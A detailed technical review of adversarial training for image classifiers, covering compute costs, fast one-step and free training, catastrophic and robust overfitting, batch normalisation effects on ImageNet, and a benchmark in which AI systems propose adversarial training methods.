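Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculate that adversarial training with 10 attack steps takes 9 times as much compute as ordinary training. The difference comes from the TRADES loss, which compares the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images. They count 20 units of compute for the attack steps and 1 for the clean output that the attack needs. The final update takes 6, because both the clean and the attacked image go forward and backward through the network. The total is 27 units, compared with 3 for ordinary training. By the same count, 30 steps with TRADES would take 22.3 times as much compute as ordinary training.

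| PGD steps | Simple count (n + 1) | Without weight gradients in the attack | The same, with TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 8 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 11 | 7.7 | 9.0 |
| 30 | 31 | 21.0 | 22.3 |

Measured training times do not consistently match either count. On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues list 5,418 minutes for PGD-7 training and 780 for ordinary training of the same network, a factor of 6.9. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, measured 105 seconds per epoch for PGD-7 and 13 seconds for a method that needs about as much computation per epoch as ordinary training, a factor of 8. One possible reason is that software often calculates the weight gradients during the attack and then discards them, whereas a careful implementation could skip them and achieve the lower count.

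### The 128-GPU run

Xie and colleagues handled the heavy computation by training on 128 Nvidia V100 GPUs, with 32 images on each, for a batch size of 4,096. The attack took 30 steps at ε = 16/255 toward a randomly chosen wrong class. It started at a random point in the allowed range in 80% of batches and at the clean image in the other 20%. Unlike Kurakin and colleagues, they updated the weights on attacked images only.

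Training for 110 epochs on 128 V100 GPUs took about 38 hours for ResNet-101 and 52 hours for ResNet-152, or about 4,864 and 6,656 GPU-hours. A single V100 would have needed about nine months to train the larger network. If adversarial training takes 21 to 31 times as long as ordinary training, ResNet-152 would have taken around two hours to train normally on the same machines.

They used synchronised stochastic gradient descent, which works like this:

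1. Every GPU holds an identical copy of the network and receives 32 different images.
2. Each GPU attacks its own images for 30 steps.
3. Each GPU computes the gradient of the loss on its attacked images with respect to the weights.
4. The GPUs exchange these gradients and average them.
5. Every copy of the network makes the same update, and only then does the next batch begin.

The GPUs synchronise their weight updates. If each GPU changed the shared weights as soon as it finished, the others would be computing gradients for outdated weights. Waiting for the slowest GPU wastes some time, but adversarial training suits synchronous updates rather well. The attack in step 2 treats each GPU's images separately, so the GPUs need to communicate only once for every 31 forward and backward passes.

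A batch of 4,096 also changes how one must set the learning rate, the number that scales each weight update. ImageNet gives only about 313 updates per epoch at this batch size, compared with 5,000 at a batch size of 256. With the same learning rate the weights would move much less in the same number of epochs. Suppose that 16 ordinary updates use batches of 256 images, a learning rate η, and gradients g₁ to g₁₆. If the weights θ barely change along the way, then

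$$\theta_{16} = \theta_0 - \eta\sum_{j=1}^{16} g_j(\theta_{j-1}) \;\approx\; \theta_0 - 16\eta\cdot\frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} g_j(\theta_0)$$

The right-hand side is a single update on all 4,096 images with a learning rate 16 times as high. The approximation is worst at the start of training, when the weights change fastest, and such a high rate can make training diverge early on. The usual solution is to start with a low rate and raise it over the first few epochs. Xie and colleagues followed a published recipe for large batches and divided the rate by 10 at epochs 35, 70 and 95.

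Few groups had 128 GPUs. Most work on cheaper methods used a smaller perturbation limit on ImageNet, ε = 2/255 or 4/255, which itself reduces the number of steps the attack needs. At 16/255 the allowed range for a pixel value spans 32 levels, but at 4/255 it spans only 8, which two steps of size 4 can cover.

### Reusing gradients

The backward pass of a weight update already carries the gradient from the loss back to the network's first layer. Taking it one layer further, to the pixels, is nearly free and yields the gradient that an attacker needs. Shafahi and colleagues built "free" adversarial training on this observation:

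1. Take a batch of images and add the perturbation δ left over from the previous batch.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and keep the gradients with respect to both the weights and the images.
3. Update the weights.
4. Move every value of δ by ε in the direction of the sign of its gradient, and clip δ to the allowed range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the same batch until it has had m updates, then go to the next batch.

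Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total number of updates the same as in ordinary training. The perturbation is always slightly out of date because step 3 changes the weights before the perturbation from step 4 is used.

Training a network on the same batch several times in a row, with fewer passes over the whole dataset, lowers its clean accuracy. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet at ε = 2/255 with an untargeted attack.

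| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-50 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0 | 0.1 |
| Free, m = 2 | 71.2 | 36.3 |
| Free, m = 4 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Free, m = 6 | 60.6 | 41.9 |
| Free, m = 8 | 58.1 | 40.0 |

Repeating each batch more than four times (m > 4) lowered both accuracies. Each run took under 50 hours on one workstation with four P100 GPUs, which are older than the V100.

On CIFAR-10, free training was about as good as PGD-7 training and took a seventh of the time. With m = 8, it reached 86.0% clean accuracy and 46.8% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for PGD-7 training. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, a ResNet-50 from free training reached 31.9% accuracy under PGD-50. One trained with PGD-2 reached 36.4% and had 4 points more clean accuracy, but took 3.5 times as long to train.

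Shafahi and colleagues point out that free training of a ResNet-152 nearly closes this gap, with 36.0% robust and 64.4% clean accuracy. But the larger network takes about 2.4 times as long to train as ResNet-50. At nearly equal accuracy, free training therefore saved about 30% of the training time rather than 70%, and the resulting network is slower to run.

### One step from a random start

Wong and colleagues asked why free training works when FGSM training fails, since each of its attack steps is just an FGSM step. They suspected the starting point. Free training begins from the previous batch's perturbation, which has little to do with the new images, so perhaps any start other than the clean image would do. Their method has four steps:

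1. Move each pixel value by a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Take one FGSM step of size 1.25ε.
3. Clip the result to the allowed range.
4. Update the weights on the altered image.

This takes twice as much computation as ordinary training by the simple count, and 1.7 times as much by the finer one. Each epoch therefore takes more computation than an epoch of free training, but the method needs far fewer epochs. Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet in 15 epochs, which took 12 hours on four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs. Free training took 52 hours on the same machine.

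| Training | ε | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-50 accuracy, 10 restarts (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, m = 4 | 2/255 | 64.4 | 43.3 | 52 |
| One step, random start | 2/255 | 60.9 | 43.4 | 12 |
| Free, m = 4 | 4/255 | 60.4 | 31.1 | 52 |
| One step, random start | 4/255 | 55.5 | 30.2 | 12 |

Robustness is nearly the same, but clean accuracy falls by 3.5 to 5 points, which the headline comparison leaves out.

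Much of the speed comes from techniques that Wong and colleagues took from a competition for fast training, rather than from the attack. They raised the learning rate steadily and then lowered it within a short run, did part of the arithmetic at half precision, and trained on small images before larger ones. Half precision alone would have cut free adversarial training from 52 hours to 39.

The CIFAR-10 experiments separate the two sources of the speedup more clearly. On the same GPU, the original PGD-7 recipe took 4,966 minutes. With the competition's tricks and a smaller network, PGD-7 training reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes, and the one-step method reached it in 6.3. Shorter, faster training of a smaller network therefore cut the time by a factor of nearly 300, and the one-step attack cut it by a further factor of about 2.8.

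Wong and colleagues conclude that their one-step method is as effective as PGD training, but their own longer runs make this doubtful. PGD-7 reached 50.7% robust accuracy in 40 epochs, while the one-step method reached 46.1% in 30. The one-step method isn't equivalent to PGD, but it is still a good tradeoff because it took 12 minutes to train rather than 69.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can fail suddenly. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes an FGSM training run on CIFAR-10 in which accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. In a repeat of the run with frequent checkpoints, the collapse took about 75 batches. Clean accuracy rose during the collapse and the network still classified the FGSM images correctly, so the training log showed no sign of a problem.

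Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. It probably explains the zeros that Mądry and colleagues got from FGSM training in 2017. Small changes to the step size or starting point can cause it. At ε = 8/255, training from a random start with a step of 10/255 gave 46.1% robust accuracy, but a step of 16/255 gave 0%, and so did a step of 8/255 from the clean image. Stopping just before the collapse preserved some robustness, with the run from the clean image keeping 38.9% robust accuracy. Wong and colleagues detected the collapse by running PGD-5 on one training batch at the end of each epoch.

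Wong and colleagues argue that the random start helps by making the perturbations more varied. FGSM from the clean image moves nearly every value by exactly ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes and can become robust only to changes of size ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) conclude in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that variety is not crucial. They argue that the random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter on average, which makes FGSM's linear approximation more accurate.

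The experiments of Wong and colleagues cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose the step raises a value that starts at a random point between −ε and ε. With a step of 1.25ε, the value ends at ε 62.5% of the time and otherwise between 0.25ε and ε. The whole perturbation is then about 11% shorter in Euclidean distance than that of FGSM. With a step of 2ε, the size at which training collapsed, every value ends at the edge wherever it started, so both the variety and the reduction in length disappear.

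Using fewer attack steps during training saves compute but can reduce robustness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that at ε = 16/255, one-step training from a random start reached 22.2% robust accuracy, compared with 30.7% for PGD-10 training.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, provide a way to measure what goes wrong. For a small change δ, the gradient at the clean image predicts a loss of ℓ(x) + δᵀ∇ℓ(x). Their linearity measure is the largest error in this prediction anywhere in the allowed range:

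$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|\,\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^\top\nabla_x\ell(x)\,\big|$$

If the clean loss is 0.5, the gradient predicts a rise of 1.0, and the actual loss after the change is 3.0, the error is 1.5. An error near zero means the loss is nearly linear around the image, so a single gradient step finds nearly the worst case. If the error is large, the loss curves, and the gradient at the clean image may give little information about where the loss is high.

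They trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with different numbers of PGD steps and tested it with a strong attack that targets every wrong class in turn.

| PGD steps in training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Typical size of γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.4 | 0.0 | about 10 |
| 2 | 83.7 | 0.0 | about 10 |
| 4 | 87.7 | 45.9 | about 0.1 |
| 8 | 87.2 | 46.0 | about 0.1 |
| 16 | 86.8 | 46.1 | about 0.1 |

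Training can lower the loss on attacked images by making the network robust or by bending the loss surface so that the training attack ends up at a harmless point. The second is called gradient masking, and it is evidently easy when the attack takes only one or two steps. Here it is an unintended result of training with a weak attack in the inner loop.

Training with two-step PGD does not always lead to collapse. Shafahi and colleagues used it on ImageNet at ε = 4/255 and got 36.4% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, it gave 16.5% under a PGD-100 attack, compared with 22.5% for PGD-7 training. The risk of collapse depends on ε, the step size and the rest of the training recipe.

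In the lower rows of the table, going from 4 steps to 16 raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points, while computation, by the finer count, rose from 3.7 to 11.7 times that of ordinary training. At least on CIFAR-10, adding more steps than are needed to prevent masking seems to be a poor use of computing time.

### Penalising the bend directly

If a bent loss surface is the problem, one can train against the bend itself. Qin and colleagues start from an inequality that follows from the definition of γ:

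$$|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)| \;\le\; |\delta^\top\nabla_x\ell(x)| + \gamma(\varepsilon,x)$$

The change in loss under any allowed attack is at most the change that the gradient predicts plus the largest error in that prediction. If training makes both small, no attack within the limit can raise the loss much. Their local linearity regulariser adds both quantities to the clean loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+\mu\,\big|\delta_*^\top\nabla_x\ell(x)\big|\Big]$$

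Here δ∗ is the change for which the gradient's prediction is most wrong, and λ and μ set the strength of the penalties. Each update goes as follows:

1. Compute the loss and its gradient at the clean image.
2. Start from a random point in the allowed range and take a few steps to find δ∗. These steps maximise the prediction error, whereas ordinary PGD maximises the loss.
3. Add the two penalties at δ∗ to the clean loss.
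4. Update the weights.

The method needs a smooth loss, so they replaced ReLU with softplus, a function of similar shape without the kink at zero.

Fewer steps are enough because the regulariser removes the curvature in the loss that would send a short attack in the wrong direction. On CIFAR-10, with two steps in training, the regulariser gave 44.5% accuracy under the strongest attack tested, while plain PGD-2 training gave 0%. One step was too few, giving 1.6% even with the regulariser.

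On ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-152 at ε = 4/255 on 128 cores of TPUv3, a Google chip for neural networks. Training with the two-step regulariser took 7 hours for 110 epochs, while PGD-30 training took 36 hours. The regulariser also gave higher accuracy, with 72.7% on clean images and 47.0% under an untargeted attack, against 69.2% and 39.7% for PGD-30. They tested on only 1,000 images, but the 7.3-point difference under attack is probably not due to chance.

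The fivefold speedup depends on the baseline using 30 steps. Qin and colleagues say that ImageNet often requires many steps to avoid masking, but they report results for different step counts only on CIFAR-10, where 4 steps did as well as 16. If 4 steps were also enough on ImageNet, plain PGD training would have taken about six hours on the same machine, slightly less than training with the regulariser. The gain in accuracy would then be the stronger argument for the method.

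It also failed to carry over to a larger perturbation limit. Qin and colleagues trained with ten steps instead of two at 16/255, the limit Xie and colleagues used. The resulting network was 13 points less accurate on clean images than one trained with PGD-30, and no more robust. They suspect that 16/255 is too large, since attacks of this size removed a kerb from one photograph and added faint objects to its white background.

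The table lists the reported ImageNet times. The chips differ in speed and the networks differ in size, so the last column gives only a rough idea of the scale.

| Source | Training | Network | ε | Hardware | Hours | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | PGD-30 | ResNet-152 | 16/255 | 128 V100 GPUs | 52 | 6,656 |
| Xie and colleagues | PGD-30 | ResNet-101 | 16/255 | 128 V100 GPUs | 38 | 4,864 |
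| Qin and colleagues | PGD-30 | ResNet-152 | 4/255 | 128 TPUv3 cores | 36 | 4,608 |
| Qin and colleagues | Local linearity, 2 steps | ResNet-152 | 4/255 | 128 TPUv3 cores | 7 | 896 |
| Shafahi and colleagues | PGD-2 | ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 4 P100 GPUs | 174 | 696 |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Free, m = 4 | ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 4 P100 GPUs | 50 | 201 |
| Wong and colleagues | One step, random start | ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 4 RTX 2080 Ti GPUs | 12 | 49 |

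### Recent remedies for the collapse

Researchers are still working on catastrophic overfitting, because a method that sometimes produces a network with no robustness saves compute only if someone detects the failure. *SORA* groups most existing remedies into three kinds: more randomness in the attack, penalties that keep the loss surface smooth, and step sizes that adapt during training. Its own method belongs mainly to the third kind.

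*SORA* also examines what a collapsed network has learned. The network does well against FGSM at some sizes of step and badly at others. In one case, after training at ε = 8/255, accuracy was high for a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply for a step of 2/255, a much weaker attack. Kurakin and colleagues had reported a similar dependence on ε in 2016. They too responded by varying the size of the perturbation, and their networks still failed against many-step attacks, so variety of this sort may not be enough. (Their recipe also gave most of the weight to clean images, which makes the comparison a loose one.)

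*SORA* uses gradients that training already produces as an early warning that accuracy under FGSM and PGD is about to diverge. One-step training computes a gradient with respect to the image before the attack step. The weight update after the step can produce a second one with almost no extra computation, as in free training. If the loss surface is nearly linear, the two gradients point in almost the same direction. In an FGSM run on CIFAR-10, their agreement began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the two accuracies visibly diverged.

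The same two gradients set the size of the next step. If v is the fraction of the original slope that remains after the step, the largest allowed step is

$$\alpha^* = \min\Big(\alpha_{\max},\ \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\Big)$$

where α₀ is a base step size. The formula treats the loss along the attack direction as a parabola. If the slope has fallen to 80% of its original value after a distance α₀, it will reach zero, at the top of the parabola, after five times that distance. On a nearly linear surface the attack therefore takes long steps, and on a bent one it takes short steps that do not jump over the peak. *SORA* then draws the actual step for each pixel value at random between zero and α*, and uses the same settings for all datasets and networks.

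Pan studies the weights rather than the attack. Many training recipes also keep a running average of the weights. When Pan's FGSM run collapsed, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches with the current weights, but stayed at 44–46% with the averaged weights. Pan then measured the network at points on the straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robust accuracy fell by about three quarters. Because the loss is nearly flat in this direction, training does almost nothing to bring the weights back.

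To remedy collapse, Pan measures accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images after each epoch, and replaces the current weights with the averaged ones if accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far. In healthy runs accuracy never dipped by more than 6.5 points, and every collapse began with a dip of at least 9.6. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.6% under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10 points, the reset came an epoch later, when the averaged weights had already deteriorated, and final accuracy was 7.9%.

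The reset does not fix plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts there too. Pan applies the reset to a one-step method that adds penalties on the difference between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images. Without the reset, half of that method's CIFAR-10 runs collapsed.

Pan also lists results from a benchmark of about 20 fast methods under the same protocol. The table shows some of these results as percentage accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. Tiny-ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer classes and much smaller images.

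| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.3 | 21.4 | 17.0 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5 | 26.9 | 19.8 |
| Free | 44.3 | 21.8 | 13.5 |
| One step, random start | 43.1 | 21.4 | 16.3 |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.5 | 27.2 | 20.5 |

Free training matches plain PGD on the two CIFAR datasets but falls 3.5 points behind on Tiny-ImageNet, a gap similar to the one Shafahi and colleagues found on ImageNet. Good results on CIFAR evidently don't reliably predict how well a faster method will do on harder images. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still uses free training for all its robust networks to avoid the extra computation that PGD requires.

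Results of one-step training from a random start on CIFAR-10 vary widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs, compared with 0.1 for PGD. Pan's method matches or slightly beats PGD with averaged weights on all three datasets. On the CIFAR datasets a run takes about an hour, compared with two for PGD, but that excludes the extra runs needed to find a different penalty strength for each dataset. The protection is also incomplete. None of the four CIFAR-10 runs with resets ended in collapse, but Pan calculates that four runs are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 53%. In one other run, robustness on the test images vanished while accuracy on the held-out images stayed high, so the check would have missed it.

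## Controlled experiments on the training recipe

Xie and colleagues tested their denoising blocks within one training recipe. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) studied how the recipe itself affects robustness on ImageNet. (Cihang Xie is the first author of both papers.) They started from the public code and settings of the 2018 ResNet-152 run and changed one element at a time. They judged each network mainly by its accuracy under a targeted attack of 2,000 steps. The baseline, a plain ResNet-152, has 39.2% accuracy under this attack.

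### Clean images in the batch

The 2018 recipe trains only on attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on each clean image together with its attacked version, weighting the two losses equally. Xie and Yuille started from this older mixture, kept all the attacked images, and removed the clean ones a fifth at a time. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Clean images kept | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | PGD-500 | PGD-2000 |
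|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78.0 | 56.2 | 35.6 | 26.6 | 20.9 |
| 80% | 77.4 | 56.8 | 39.6 | 28.7 | 20.3 |
| 60% | 75.5 | 54.6 | 40.3 | 23.5 | 15.3 |
| 40% | 73.9 | 54.1 | 40.2 | 33.6 | 29.1 |
| 20% | 68.0 | 54.6 | 40.6 | 34.6 | 32.1 |
| None | 62.3 | 52.5 | 41.7 | 39.6 | 39.2 |

Removing all the clean images from training nearly doubles accuracy under the longest attack but lowers clean accuracy by almost 16 points. Robustness doesn't rise steadily as clean images are removed, and the network trained with 60% of the clean images is the least robust of all.

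A 10-step test would have reversed the ranking of the first and last networks. The mixed network loses another 5.7 points between 500 and 2,000 steps, while the network trained without clean images loses 0.4, so an even longer attack would probably widen the gap. This may partly explain why Kurakin and colleagues gained nothing from many-step training in 2016, since half of the images in each of their batches were clean.

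### Batch normalisation and the two-domain hypothesis

Xie and Yuille traced the problem to batch normalisation, which treats each channel (the output of one filter) separately. During training it computes the channel's mean μ and variance σ² over all the images in the batch, and replaces every value z with

$$\hat z = a\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}} + b$$

where training learns a and b, and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An image's features therefore depend on the other images in its batch.

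Their explanation, the two-domain hypothesis, is that clean and attacked images behave like samples from two different distributions, so statistics computed over a mixture fit neither. Suppose that in one channel the clean images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the attacked images have mean 1 and standard deviation 2. An equal mixture has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.66. After normalisation, the clean values have mean −0.30 and standard deviation 0.60, and the attacked values have mean 0.30 and standard deviation 1.21. Later layers then have to process two kinds of input on different scales. Xie and Yuille compared 20 randomly chosen channels and found that attacked images produced larger means and variances than clean ones.

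They tested the hypothesis in two ways, both with all the clean images back in training. First they gave the network separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked batches, but shared all the convolutional filters. Using the layers for attacked batches, the network had 38.3% accuracy under PGD-2000. Using the layers for clean batches, it classified 79.3% of clean images correctly, slightly more than an ordinary network's 78.9%.

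Their second test replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which computes statistics over groups of channels within a single image, so images don't affect one another. This network kept 39.0% accuracy under PGD-2000. Its clean accuracy was 67.5%, five points higher than that of the network trained only on attacked images. This is arguably the study's most useful result, because the change recovers some clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness.

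Both tests support the idea that shared statistics cause most of the loss in robustness, but separate statistics don't remove it entirely. With 5, 10 or 20 attack steps in training instead of 30, the network with two sets of layers was four to five points less robust than one trained without clean images. The two-set network is also awkward to use, since nobody knows at test time whether an image has been attacked. When it used the layers for attacked images, it classified only 64.4% of clean images correctly.

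Robustness comes from training the filters on attacked images, not from the normalisation layers. Xie and Yuille took the network trained on attacked images and retrained only its normalisation layers on clean images for a few epochs. Clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%, so filters learned from attacked images also work reasonably well on clean ones. When they instead adapted the normalisation layers of an ordinary network to attacked images, its accuracy under PGD-2000 was 0%.

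The harm from mixing depends on the setting. Xie and Yuille found that mixed training with ordinary batch normalisation could produce robust networks at ε = 8/255, and they cite similar results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. They suggest that smaller changes or simpler images bring the two distributions closer.

### Using the same statistics in training and testing

Batch normalisation causes a second, smaller problem. At test time a network may receive a single image, so the layer uses running averages accumulated during training instead of batch statistics. After ordinary training the two are close, and the switch does no harm. In the adversarially trained ResNet-152, the means matched but the variances on some channels did not.

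To correct the mismatch between training and testing, Xie and Yuille used the running statistics during the last 10 of the 110 epochs. This raised accuracy under PGD-2000 from 39.2% to 42.2%, with no extra computation and almost no change in clean accuracy. Xie and colleagues credited their denoising blocks with a gain of about the same size.

They repeated the comparison for three training strategies, each with four different numbers of attack steps. Robustness rose in all 12 cases, by 1.3 to 3.3 points, with an average of 2.4. No other finding in the study was repeated as many times.

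### Fewer attack steps

Qin and colleagues had found that a few attack steps are enough on CIFAR-10, and Xie and Yuille's runs show how far this holds on ImageNet at a much larger ε. The table gives percentage accuracy under PGD-2000.

| Steps in training | Step size | Attacked images only | Mixed, shared statistics | Mixed, separate statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 39.2 | 20.9 | 38.3 |
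| 20 | 1 | 38.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| 10 | 2 | 36.8 | 3.2 | 32.8 |
| 5 | 4 | 35.9 | 0.0 | 31.2 |

Without clean images, going from 30 steps to 5 loses 3.3 points. Part of that loss may come from how far each attack can move a pixel value, rather than from the number of steps. The three shorter attacks can each move it by at most 20 levels in total, while the 30-step attack can move it by 30, and the allowed range is 32 wide. Among the three attacks with equal reach, going from 20 steps to 5 loses 2.3 points.

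This is a small drop for a large reduction in computation, since 5-step training takes only about a fifth as much as 30-step training. With running statistics in the last epochs, the 5-step recipe reached 37.8% accuracy under PGD-2000 and 66.9% on clean images. The original 30-step recipe is 1.4 points more accurate under PGD-2000 and 4.6 points less accurate on clean images.

With clean images and shared statistics, training with fewer attack steps removes nearly all the robustness. The network trained this way with 5 steps kept 41.5% accuracy under a 10-step attack, but only 17.6% under 20 steps and 0.2% under 100. Testing with only 10 steps would have made it look fairly robust.

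### Depth

Mądry and colleagues had argued from experiments on small images that robust networks need more capacity. Xie and Yuille tested this on ImageNet by adding layers, training only on attacked images, and using running statistics in the last 10 epochs.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-10 (%) | PGD-2000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.1 | 52.4 | 42.2 |
| ResNet-200 | 63.5 | 53.8 | 43.8 |
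| ResNet-338 | 65.4 | 55.5 | 44.6 |
| ResNet-518 | 66.7 | 56.7 | 46.2 |
| ResNet-638 | 67.2 | 57.2 | 46.7 |

With adversarial training, going from ResNet-152 to ResNet-338 raises robust accuracy by 2.4 points, and both clean and robust accuracy were still rising at 638 layers. With ordinary training on clean images, the same extra depth adds only 0.5 points of clean accuracy, and the gains level off after ResNet-200. Xie and Yuille conclude that even a network as deep as ResNet-152 underfits attacked images.

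The improvement takes a lot of compute. Over the whole range, each doubling of depth adds about 2.2 points of robustness. If training time grows in proportion to depth, ResNet-638 would have needed about nine days on the 128 GPUs that trained ResNet-152 in 52 hours. These runs varied only depth, so they don't show how width, activation functions or the use of transformers affects robustness.

Any addition that makes a network deeper or wider may help for that reason alone, so a fair test of a new layer needs a control with similar capacity.

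### Single runs and one kind of attack

Each of these figures comes from one training run, without error bars, so it is hard to tell whether small differences are real. Xie and Yuille's batch-size experiment gives a rough estimate of the variation between runs. They trained the same network with five batch sizes between 512 and 8,192, and accuracy under PGD-2000 ranged from 41.9% to 43.3%, with the best result at 2,048. If chance produced all of this variation, the standard deviation between runs would be about 0.65 points, and two single runs would have to differ by about 1.8 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

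By this standard, the effects of clean images, cutting 30 steps to 5, and much greater depth are probably real. The one-point loss from 30 steps to 20 could easily be chance, and so could the differences between 39.2%, 39.0% and 38.3% in the normalisation tests. Five runs are too few for a good estimate of the variation between runs, and batch size may have a real effect. The variation may also be larger for mixed training, which would explain the odd result with 60% of the clean images.

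The test attack is the same kind as the training attack. Both target a random class and use the same ε, and in the 30-step runs they also use the same step size. An untargeted attack might lower some recipes' results more than others, which could change the ranking of recipes that scored similarly.

### Robust overfitting and when to stop

Xie and Yuille trained every network for 110 epochs. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that a network trained to the end can lose much of the robustness it has gained. In their CIFAR-10 run, robust accuracy on test images peaked shortly after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100, then declined. They called this robust overfitting. It is slower than the catastrophic overfitting of one-step training, and it also affects many-step PGD training and TRADES.

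The table converts their error rates under L-infinity PGD attacks to accuracy. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | ε | Best epoch (%) | End of training (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |

The drop on ImageNet is by far the largest, but also the least certain. The final figures are averages over the last five epochs, and accuracy over those epochs had a spread of 8.9 points on ImageNet, compared with about 0.4 on the other datasets. The drop on ImageNet therefore seems to have been more erratic than a slow decline.

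Rice and colleagues' remedy is early stopping, which means using the network saved at its best epoch. Zhang and colleagues had reported that TRADES beat plain PGD training by almost ten points on CIFAR-10, but Rice and colleagues found that this lead depends on stopping early. In Rice and colleagues' run, TRADES peaked at 55.9% and fell to 49.4% by the end. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 56.8%, so most of the apparent advantage of TRADES came from when training stopped.

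Their figures are slightly inflated because they chose the best epoch on the same test images they used to report accuracy, rather than on separate held-out images. However, this bias applies to both methods and is unlikely to explain a gap of several points.

Robust overfitting may have distorted the ImageNet comparisons of Xie and Yuille. They cut the learning rate at epoch 35 and trained for another 75 epochs, long enough for robustness to decline. If it declines faster under some recipes than others, a comparison at epoch 110 partly measures that difference. But their networks kept improving with depth, which suggests underfitting. The two findings may be compatible, since training at ε = 16/255 is much harder than at 4/255 and leaves a network less spare capacity to memorise its training images.

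Rice and colleagues also tried to prevent the decline. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the decline more gradual without preventing it, and lowered the peak. They also tried penalties on large weights and two kinds of data augmentation: cutout, which hides a random patch of each image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. None of these beat early stopping, and combining them with early stopping helped little. Extra unlabelled data made accuracy fluctuate from epoch to epoch, but some of the resulting networks were better than those from early stopping alone.

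Extra training data has since become an important part of the best CIFAR-10 recipes. In April 2026, the top network on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, had 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues had trained it with 300 million additional synthetic images.

Averaging the weights over many updates is another way to protect the final network. In the benchmark results Pan lists, it helped PGD training least on Tiny-ImageNet, the dataset closest to ImageNet, so the gain may not carry over to ImageNet in full. Similarly, an augmentation such as cutout or mixup that fails on 50,000 small training images may behave differently on 1.28 million large ones.

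### Asking AI systems for a better recipe

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) includes L-infinity adversarial training among its 140 tasks, which test whether AI systems can invent machine learning methods. The system may rewrite the training loss and the attack used in training. The benchmark fixes the data, networks, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and test attacks, so any gain must come from the method. This also means the system cannot change the normalisation layers, depth or training length.

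The benchmark tests each method in four settings: a small network on MNIST, a ResNet-18 and a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The baselines are ordinary training, PGD training, TRADES, MART and AWP. MART gives more weight to images the network is unsure of. AWP also perturbs the network's weights in a harmful direction before each update, and the benchmark combines it with TRADES.

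On each measure, the worst of these human methods scores 0 and the best scores 50. The score for a task is the geometric mean over its settings, so a low score in one setting reduces it sharply. Each AI system could take 20 actions, including three test runs, and had access to the code of all the human methods.

None of the five systems matched the best human methods, which averaged 45.6 across the eight tasks on trustworthy machine learning, including adversarial training. GPT-5.4 came closest with 39.4, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro (33.5), Qwen 3.6 Plus (31.2), Claude Opus 4.6 (27.6) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (26.2). The other seven tasks cover topics such as privacy and poisoned training data, so these averages don't show whether any system beat PGD training, TRADES, MART or AWP at adversarial training itself. Stronger models have since replaced all five.

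Expert reviewers examined two of the adversarial training methods in detail. GPT-5.4 changed the attack to both raise the cross-entropy loss and narrow the gap between the true class's score and the highest wrong score. This attack is close to the one Robey and colleagues had argued for. The training loss gives more weight to images with a small gap or low confidence. The reviewers called GPT-5.4's method the most distinctive of the five.

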